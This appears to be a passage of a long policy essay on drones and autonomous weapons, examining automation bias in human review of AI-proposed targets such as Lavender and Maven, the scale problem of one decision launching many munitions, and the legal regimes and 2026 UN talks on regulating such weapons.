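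Drones, like the munition, have to be judged against what they replace. Ord thinks they may spare civilians when they replace bombers, since they can fly closer and get a better view of the target, but may endanger more civilians when they replace troops on the ground. The comparison with troops is uncertain, however, because he also cites Avery Plaw's figures for Pakistan from 2004 to 2010, in which drones killed 17 intended targets for every civilian, compared with 4 for Pakistan's special forces and 3 for its army.

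Taken at face value, these figures mean that drones would kill about 6 civilians for every 100 targets and the special forces 25. Drones would still kill more civilians overall if they killed more than about four times as many targets. But according to Walzer, independent estimates of the civilian share of deaths from American drone attacks in Pakistan ranged from 7% to 40%. At 40%, drones killed about 67 civilians for every 100 targets, so they would have killed more civilians than the special forces even with the same number of targets.

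Those strikes used large, expensive aircraft. The Predator cost just over $4 million, much less than the $17 million crewed plane in Lin-Greenberg's games but more than most militias could afford. At least two dozen countries had armed drones in 2014, according to Ord, and Lin-Greenberg reported in 2022 that over 80 operated aerial drones of some kind. Small drones cost far less and have spread further. CNAS noted in 2016 that both states and armed groups had already sent drones into other countries' territory.

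Ukraine is the clearest case of cheap drones in a large war. According to Vertex, a military publication, Ukrainians began using small drones after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the number of drones on both sides grew rapidly after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Soldiers now use them all along the front to scout, find targets, attack and communicate. Air defences have made flying so dangerous that neither side wants to send crewed aircraft across the other's lines.

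Drones can hardly have lowered the threshold for Ukraine's decision to fight, since Russia had already invaded. Many drone attacks there probably replace attacks by artillery, or by aircraft that can't reach their targets. But a cheap drone may also make it worth attacking a single soldier or a parked car that nobody would have fired a shell at. Because these attacks happen in a war that has already begun, opinion surveys about starting a war are weak evidence about them.

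People usually quote two figures about such a war, the number of drones its factories build and the share of casualties drones cause. Neither shows whether drones have replaced other weapons or added to the casualties. Suppose artillery used to cause 1,000 casualties a month, and drones now cause three-quarters of all casualties. If the monthly total is still 1,000, drones cause 750 and have only replaced some of the artillery fire. If the total is now 4,000, drones cause 3,000 and artillery still causes 1,000, so the drone casualties are all additional. Production figures are even less informative, because many drones only scout and others crash or are jammed before they reach a target.

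Even monthly totals would not show whether drone attacks replace artillery fire or add to it, because the totals also depend on how hard each side is attacking and how many shells it has. Windy days might allow a better comparison, since high winds ground small drones but not guns. Researchers could check whether artillery fire increases on those days, and by how much. If it made up for nearly all the missing drone attacks, most of those attacks were replacing artillery fire. If there were fewer attacks overall, many of the missing ones were probably additions, though some might only have been postponed until the wind dropped. This comparison would require daily records of attacks by each kind of weapon, which armies rarely publish while they are fighting.

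Some armed groups, such as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, have no air force. If such a group has no aircraft or long-range missiles, its drone strikes on cities far behind the front can't have replaced air raids. They may have replaced ground offensives or car bombs, but at that distance the most likely alternative is often no attack. The case that drones add attacks, rather than replace other kinds, is therefore stronger here than in Ukraine, even though a pilot may choose each drone's target and decide when to strike.

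## Whether human approval holds when machines propose and multiply targets

A drone pilot deals with one target at a time, so the number of attacks depends partly on how many people an army has available to find and strike targets. Decision-support systems relax that limit by proposing targets for a human to approve. Suppose a person must approve every attack, and 20 reviewers work eight-hour shifts without a break. They can check 320 targets a day at 30 minutes per target, or 28,800 at 20 seconds per target.

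Critics of software that proposes targets often conflate two claims. The first is that the software weakens human control because people stop judging the proposals they approve. The second is that it can increase the harm one person can order even when control stays intact. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the software is wrong about one target in ten, and a 30-minute check catches 80% of its mistakes while a 20-second check catches 10%.

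| | Targets checked per day | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 30 minutes each | 320 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 20 reviewers, 20 seconds each | 28,800 | 2,880 | 2,592 |
| 1,800 reviewers, 30 minutes each | 28,800 | 2,880 | 576 |

Reviewers approve 405 times as many wrong targets in the second row as in the first. Worse checking accounts for a factor of 4.5, and the larger number of targets for a factor of 90. In the third row, the army has hired enough reviewers to check every target as carefully as the original 20 did. Human control over each attack is no weaker than in the first row, but reviewers still approve 90 times as many wrong targets.

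### Three limits on the person who approves

Schwarz makes the fullest argument for the first claim in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She thinks that people working inside a fast, AI-driven targeting system face cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits, and she doubts that they can make morally meaningful decisions under these limits.

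The cognitive limit concerns how people think when they use computers. Schwarz follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey in distinguishing deliberative reasoning, which is slow and draws heavily on memory, from automatic reasoning, which handles routine events. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. They tend to reason this way with computers, which leads to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome this bias. But engineers update AI systems often, so an operator's understanding of how the system behaves may be out of date by the time she needs it.

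The epistemic limit concerns what the operator can know. The software can use only what someone has recorded as data, and it works better with fixed categories such as chairs and birds than with friendship, enmity or identity. Schwarz compares a recommendation from software with an order from a commander. If a commander orders an attack that puts dark-skinned people at greater risk, the operator probably knows something of the commander's background and prejudices, and can judge whether to challenge him. She doesn't have this knowledge about the software, even if its training data gave it the same bias.

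The speed of these systems limits human control. Ship defences such as Phalanx find, assess and shoot at an incoming missile within seconds. Schwarz quotes a warning by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, that if a machine works faster than we can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". She adds that software which recommends actions creates a sense of urgency even when there is time to think. In a shorter version for the Red Cross's law blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, she suggests that this urgency might also affect how officials interpret "necessity" and "imminence" when they justify using force.

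These limits affect some systems more than others. A sailor defending a ship has only seconds to decide because the missile will arrive in seconds, but he needs to know little about it beyond its speed and course. An analyst reviewing a list of suspected fighters needs to know a great deal about each one, but usually nothing forces her to decide within a minute. If she has only 20 seconds, it is generally because her superiors want more targets, and they could give her longer. Schwarz's pessimism therefore seems justified where time is short and the judgement is difficult, but too strong where an army could slow down.

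### How often people follow bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge, from features such as its tail shape, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer. Some rounds had no advice.

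People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the way beginners in many subjects become overconfident. But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge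 of and trust in AI.

Cadets also weighed advice roughly as a careful officer should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

Kahn and her colleagues suggest that military training explains the difference, but accept that they cannot prove it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't do the task has little reason to prefer their own answer, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this gap in accuracy. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

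The paper reports that both groups ignored correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as a sign of excessive distrust. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, and they report 1,592 of these for the public. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would have had only about 1,560 easy rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed with them.

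Neither experiment closely resembled a targeting room. The cadets saw ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, while each of the 20 reviewers would see 1,440 targets in a shift at 20 seconds per target. The advice in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, which gave people reason to be wary. According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier research consistently found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is always highly accurate.

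Better software may therefore weaken the human check while reducing the total number of mistakes. Suppose one system is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and its reviewers accept half of its mistakes, so 5 in 100 get through. Another is wrong about 1 in 100, but its reviewers trust it more and accept 90% of its mistakes, so 0.9 in 100 get through. The second system is safer per target, although its reviewers contribute almost nothing. At 28,800 targets a day, they would still approve about 259 wrong ones.

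### Air defences and their operators

Armies' longest experience of this problem is with air defences, which at least 89 of them operate. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) treats these systems as a warning. It catalogues the automated features of 28 of them and examines accidents in which four such systems brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. As engineers automated more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". An operator may have nothing to do for days, then have seconds to decide whether the computer has misidentified a radar contact.

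In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two such accidents, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to errors in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

Operators can also trust their computers too little. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Bode and Watts include the same flight among their cases of failed interaction between people and machines. The two accounts are compatible, since a crew can have the final decision and still lack the time or composure to make it well. Together, the Patriot accidents and the loss of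 Flight 655 show that telling operators to trust their computers less would not be enough.

Bode and Watts think operators need to understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know what is going on around them, and be able to question the system's choices and abort an attack. They consider rigorous training necessary but warn that it won't solve every problem.

Bode and Watts studied accidents in depth, so their work can't show how often operators supervise these systems well or how many people the systems have saved. They also argue, independently of accident rates, that decades of use have quietly lowered the standard for adequate control. Wood notes that hardly anyone objects to missile defences, and infers that a person need not be in or on the loop. Bode and Watts would say that people stopped objecting because they got used to operators doing so little. This is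 a fair warning against treating familiarity as evidence of adequate control, but it doesn't show that anyone should slow down a weapon that shoots only at incoming missiles.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of the debate about software that proposes people as targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to generate tens of thousands of human targets. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male, and called people in his position a "rubber stamp" (Longreads, 2024). The sources said the system had listed up to 37,000 people and was 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024).

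Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how such a system probably works. Engineers give an algorithm data about people the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm finds traits these people share, looks for the same traits in the rest of the population, and gives each person a score. Officers then choose the score above which someone counts as a target. A book by Yossi Sariel, who headed the signals intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar machine and suggests what might raise a score, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones.

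A second system, the Gospel, lists buildings and other structures to attack. A third, "Where's Daddy?", tracks phones and notifies operators when a marked person enters a particular place, reportedly often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does this, but could not document when or where the army used any of these systems, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

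The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and staff must separately assess the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

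The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch found, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the unit had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

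How carefully people checked the targets is much less certain. The army described what its directives require and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. The Conversation repeats a report that an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all". But Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. RUSI, a British defence institute, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

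If the officers' figures are right, twenty reviewers spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people would have needed about 116 eight-hour days. At 20 seconds each, they would have finished early on the second day. If "90% accurate" means that nine in ten people on the list belonged to an armed group, then 3,700 did not. Checking that a target was male would catch only the women and girls among them, and would miss a man who had inherited a fighter's phone.

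Even if Kahn and her colleagues are right about the seconds, someone still has to choose the threshold score for targets. A commander who accepts a lower score gets more targets from the same software, and a larger share of them will probably be wrong. A human chooses this input, and one person can make that choice once for thousands of people.

Sariel's book presents such a machine as a remedy for a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). But the approval part of that bottleneck is where humans exercise control.

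### Targeting software in 2025 and 2026

Armies have since used targeting software in larger wars. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that it had deployed Delta across all levels of its forces. Delta combines data from battlefield sensors and makes recommendations. The main American system is Maven Smart System. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 people.

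US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn and her colleagues cite, commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. This is good evidence that software sped up the campaign, but little evidence of how well people checked the targets, because people can receive information faster without judging it faster.

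Faster information gathering puts pressure on human judgement, though. Suppose staff once spent ten hours gathering information about a target and half an hour reviewing it, so that review took about 5% of the time. If software cuts the gathering to five minutes, the same review takes about 86% of the time. An officer who wants to go faster then has almost nothing to cut except the review.

The time reviewers spend on each target and the number of proposals they reject would help show whether their approval is still meaningful. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the software is very accurate or that the reviewers are not checking its proposals carefully. An army could find out which by secretly inserting proposals it knows to be wrong into a training copy of the system and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they caught only 15 out of 100, their approval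 could not reasonably be called a safeguard.

### One decision and a thousand munitions

The second claim doesn't depend on careless approval. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and elsewhere, that when weapons need no human supervision, an attacker can kill more people just by launching more weapons. To kill a million people with rifles, a leader has to recruit, feed and command a great many soldiers. If each weapon finds its own victims, he needs only enough weapons and a few people to launch them. Small drones are cheap, so Russell thinks autonomous versions could become weapons of mass destruction. He also thinks they could be more tempting to use than nuclear weapons, since an attacker could choose which people to kill and leave the city standing.

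A bomber crew can already kill thousands of people, but with a million drones, nobody would have to look at a target and decide to attack it. Other obstacles would remain. Somebody still has to build, store, charge and transport the drones, and the other side will try to jam them or shoot them down. These are good reasons to doubt that a small group could carry out such an attack easily.

A rule of one human judgement per attack would put such a person back, and it would cap the scale:

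Most attacks per day = reviewers × hours worked by each ÷ hours per judgement

The 20 reviewers can assess 20 × 8 ÷ 0.5, or 320, attacks a day. A thousand attacks would take them just over three days, and ten thousand about a month. If the commander of the anti-tank munitions sets the parameters once for a thousand of them, she makes one judgement, which she could apply to ten thousand just as quickly.

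The cap depends on how long each judgement takes. If reviewers spend 20 seconds on each, it rises to 28,800 judgements a day, which would hardly restrain any army. The two claims are therefore distinct but related, because a requirement for human approval limits the scale of an attack only if something also ensures that people spend enough time on each judgement.

Launching many weapons at once also prevents an army from learning from early mistakes. Suppose a commander believes that each munition will make 0.01 wrongful attacks on average, but because of an error in her planning the true figure is 0.6. If she launches them one at a time and inspects the wreckage after each mission, she has a 95% chance of finding a wrongful attack within five missions. If she launches a thousand together over similar ground, she should expect 600 wrongful attacks before anyone can correct the error.

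Wood's answer to Russell is stronger than it may first appear. He requires whoever launches a weapon to be able to foresee roughly what it will do, and a commander cannot foresee what a thousand munitions will meet in a thousand valleys unless someone has scouted all the valleys. If she took this requirement seriously, preparation would grow with the number of munitions, which would limit how many she could use. But the munitions will launch even if no one has scouted the valleys. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, while Russell worries about people who do not.

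### Soldiers who refuse

A leader who wants to massacre civilians has usually needed soldiers willing to do it, and replacing them with machines removes people who might refuse. During the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam, some American soldiers refused to shoot. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers.

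The number of people needed to carry out an unlawful order also affects the chance that someone refuses. If each person has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is 95% with five people but only 37% with a hundred. In reality, soldiers influence one another, so refusals come in clusters or not at all, and a leader can often replace someone who refuses. Even so, a plan that needs more people creates more chances for someone to object, warn the victims or testify later.

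Schwarz reports a related argument from the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus that people can show mercy or pity even to an enemy. A soldier may let a frightened opponent escape although the law would allow him to shoot. The anti-tank munition can't show such mercy, and neither can a reviewer who has 20 seconds and a photograph.

The usual reply is that machines would not commit crimes of rage or fear. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself and will not take revenge for dead friends. My Lai also supports his argument, since many of the soldiers who killed the villagers were angry and afraid after losing comrades to mines and booby traps.

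The two arguments concern different crimes. Machines could prevent crimes that soldiers commit against their leaders' wishes, but they could also make it easier to commit crimes that leaders order. An army whose government tries to obey the law may therefore have more to gain from these machines, while people living under a government prepared to kill them have more to lose. The gain is hard to weigh against the loss because the same weapon can be sold to both kinds of government, and one kind can turn into the other.

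Engineers could try to build refusal into the weapon, for instance by programming it not to fire near a hospital. But whoever controls the software can usually remove such a limit, whereas nobody could have removed Thompson's ability to refuse. Governments may also object to suppliers who build in their own limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Weapons that finish attacks by themselves

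The strongest evidence that armies use weapons that complete attacks without a person approving each one still comes from air defences. These fire at missiles and aircraft, usually with a human on the loop. Some older offensive weapons are also designed to choose their own targets. Israel's Harpy, for example, circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it.

The evidence about newer weapons that seek out vehicles or people is weaker. Many are loitering munitions, which wait over an area before diving at a target, and some use AI to help recognise objects. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says people usually approve these munitions' attacks, but they appear to have the potential to apply force without human intervention.

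In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, which it said were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had attacked anyone in that mode, though news outlets described this as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks on vehicles without human oversight, but as the manufacturer it had an interest in advertising what they could do.

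With many of the drones that people call autonomous in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming would cut the radio link. Because a person selects the target, these drones aren't autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The Institute for the Study of War titled its June 2025 review of Russian and Ukrainian efforts *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The fighting has continued since then, and both sides have a strong reason to develop drones that can find targets without a radio link.

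Outsiders will find it hard to confirm when this happens. If a drone loses contact with its pilot and then hits a truck, the wreckage may not show whether the pilot chose the truck before contact was lost or the drone chose it afterwards. Investigators would need the drone's logs or a record of its radio link, which usually only the army that launched it has.

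## Rules on how weapons are used and rules on which weapons may exist

A rule that a person must choose every target will be hard to enforce if outsiders cannot tell whether a pilot or a drone chose a truck as a target. States could instead agree not to own drones that can choose targets, so nobody would have to reconstruct individual attacks. But most existing rules, and most of those being discussed in Geneva, govern how armies use weapons and leave states free to own them.

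A rule can cover a single use of a weapon, a class of uses, or the option of having it. The commander's duty to cancel an attack once she learns the target is a tractor covers a single use. An order that keeps the anti-tank munition out of farming country covers a class of uses. A treaty that forbids her country to build or buy the munition removes the option, however careful the commander is.

### Legal review of new weapons

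Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, after which the NGO Article 36 is named, is the closest thing in existing law to a general check on which weapons may exist. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

A state has no lawful use for a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, for instance because nobody can aim it at a specific target. If a weapon would be unlawful only in some circumstances, lawyers can approve it with conditions. They would probably approve the anti-tank munition for thinly populated country and forbid it near building sites, which is roughly what Wood's limits of place and time would achieve.

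Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results, and no international body checks the reviews. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol, reviewers have to consider a weapon's normal expected use, but not every way someone might misuse it. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy.

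A defence minister would not learn from even an honest and thorough review how many missions her commanders will fly, whether a militia will capture the munition or whether a rival will buy one too. Reviewers check whether the weapon complies with the law and do not assess what would happen without it. The law of armed conflict does not prohibit a weapon merely because it makes fighting more likely. The United Nations Charter limits when states may use force, but a government does not breach it by buying a weapon it would be tempted to use.

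Reviews can also be quick. On 28 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for a weapon that shoots only at drones, but it would be tight for the anti-tank munition if the lawyers had to work out which kinds of area it is safe to use in.

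### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

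Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* that American officials avoid the word "control" because it may suggest a machine that depends on constant human input. They quote an American statement to the CCW experts that an operator who reflexively approves every recommended strike might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement. Roff and Moyes used almost the same example to show a lack of meaningful control, so the disagreement is partly about words. But the statement also says that people can exercise judgement through automation. On that view, which is close to Wood's, the munition carries out whatever judgement the commander put into its settings.

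The directive does not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but the deputy secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. The 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates.

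The requirements for testing are more definite. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. The anti-tank munition can't get further input, so its engineers would have to show that it reliably stops.

How the army describes the munition's targets may determine whether it needs the senior officials' approval. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The swarm seems to count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected a particular formation. But if the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may look for them one by one. The munition, running the same software, could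 be semi-autonomous when soldiers launch it at a formation and autonomous when they launch it at any tank in the valley.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy.

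The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April without announcing the change. The revised doctrine anticipates more autonomy, including "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, because the passage on autonomy is in a chapter about the future.

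### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the use of the rest. It set out this position in 2021 and repeated it after the Geneva conference, as Anews reports.

The ban on unpredictable weapons might rule out fewer weapons than it seems to. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and Wood, who defends off-the-loop weapons, would also exclude systems that learn in the field. Predictability also depends on the setting, so the ban could become another rule about where armies may use weapons.

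The ban on weapons that target people would rule out some weapons that armies could probably use lawfully. Firlej and Taeihagh mention a Samsung sentry gun that can pick out targets by motion. Such a gun might pass a legal review if it guarded a fenced strip of border where civilians never go. The ICRC would prohibit it anyway, partly because it thinks machines should not decide to kill people. Another reason for the ban is practical. Sensors are poor at reading the behaviour that shows whether someone is a fighter, is wounded or wants to surrender, whereas they can recognise a tank by its appearance, whatever its crew intends.

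The line between targeting objects and targeting people is blurry, since the anti-tank munition targets a vehicle but kills the people inside. A crew standing on the hull with their hands up would depend on the ICRC's remaining restrictions for protection. These would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, restrict the area, duration and scale of their use, keep them away from civilians, and require supervision that lets a person intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Under these rules, an army could probably keep the munition only if it added a radio link.

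The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the CCW's experts, was less demanding. Under it, states should make sure that users can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon destroys or disables itself, so a timer might be enough. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself.

The draft's limit on engagements came closest to addressing the problem of scale. It would stop a commander from giving one order to ten thousand munitions, if states set it low enough. But it applied to each operation separately, so an army could comply with it on each of a thousand night missions without ever deciding whether to carry out that many.

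The draft also had a clause barring states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, except a few for training and for developing countermeasures. This goes further than a ban on use, which would still allow states to keep stockpiles that could be stolen or sold. However, the clause removes only weapons that a law-abiding army already could not use.

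The table compares the munition with a version that engineers have altered to attack people on foot.

| Rule | Anti-tank munition | Version that attacks people |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Probably lawful away from civilian vehicles | Perhaps lawful in a few empty places |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allowed, usually after senior approval | Allowed, usually after senior approval |
| Experts' draft of December 2025 | Allowed within limits of time, area and number | Seemingly excluded, since states should restrict use to "military objects" |
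| ICRC proposal | Allowed if a person can supervise it and switch it off | Prohibited |

### What states agreed in 2026

The experts replaced the draft with a final report in September. Before they adopted it, their chair stated for the record that whether a system fits their description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it "is capable of", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In the same statement, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

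A definition based on capability covers many weapons. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone that can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, although its maker has said that operators approve each engagement. Under the directive, that approval could make the Altius semi-autonomous, but on the chair's reading it may well be an autonomous weapon. A capability test suits rules about which weapons may exist, because inspectors can apply it to a weapon nobody has fired. It also makes a complete ban harder to accept, because the ban would cover weapons that armies now operate with human approval.

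The final text seems to have made some duties stricter. The December draft said that states "should" carry out legal reviews. Judging by Türkiye's statement at the closing session, the paragraph on reviews said "must" by then. But Türkiye recorded its understanding that each state need do only what its own existing obligations require, and that the references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. If other states read the text this way, the change from "should" to "must" will have little effect.

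In October, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the General Assembly calling on states to negotiate an instrument. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and support had not grown since 2023, when the same committee approved its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. But the resolutions had become more demanding. In 2023 the committee mainly asked for a report on states' views. The 2024 resolution set up consultations but left out treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

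Both earlier resolutions warn of an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. No rule about single attacks can address these effects. The experts' task in Geneva, by contrast, is to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. That law governs conduct once fighting has begun, so it does not cover whether a weapon makes states readier to fight.

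Before the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "elaborate". The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure led to several meetings being cancelled. The final session ran past four in the morning on 21 November.

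The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president said the talks would clarify which weapons the law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. So after more than a decade, states have not decided which options, if any, to remove.

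### Reasons for and against a treaty

More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Supporters worry that users cannot predict or limit these weapons' actions well enough to protect civilians, and that nobody will be held responsible for the results. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals will find weapons that target people increasingly easy to get unless states prohibit them. Supporters also want to act before armies come to depend on the weapons, which is Collingridge's argument for early control.

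The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Opponents argue that the law of armed conflict already covers every weapon, so states only need to apply it. Russia said in 2023 that the General Assembly's resolution would undermine the CCW's work. Türkiye wants any document to record points of agreement rather than lead to a treaty. It also says the document should not limit legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

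The claim that existing law is enough is a good argument against a treaty that would mostly repeat that law, as much of the December draft did. Restating the law can still help, because "adequately anticipated" is easier to apply when it comes with limits on time and area. But the claim doesn't answer fears about arms races and easier wars, since existing law hardly addresses them. Supporters of a treaty raised these fears in New York, but a treaty along the lines of the Geneva text would do little about them even if every state joined it.

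The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would do more. It would apply however carefully each user planned, and it would remove the kind of weapon Russell fears most, one that lets a few people order the deaths of a great many others.

### Two weapons that states gave up

States have prohibited a type of weapon before. In 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident. The United States, Russia and China joined, and armies do not seem to have adopted blinding lasers since.

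The landmine treaty of 1997 goes much further. Its members may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they have destroyed more than 50 million of them. The treaty defines these mines as those set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It still allows mines that a soldier detonates on command and mines designed for vehicles. Members gave up a weapon that kills people without anyone deciding to kill them at that moment, which makes the treaty a close precedent for the ICRC's proposal.

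Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the CCW, where decisions by consensus had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China could not block the treaty, but they did not join it. Stop Killer Robots has identified the General Assembly as a similar way around the CCW. The General Assembly could produce a strong treaty quickly, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

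States can also leave a treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty, with effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war is over.

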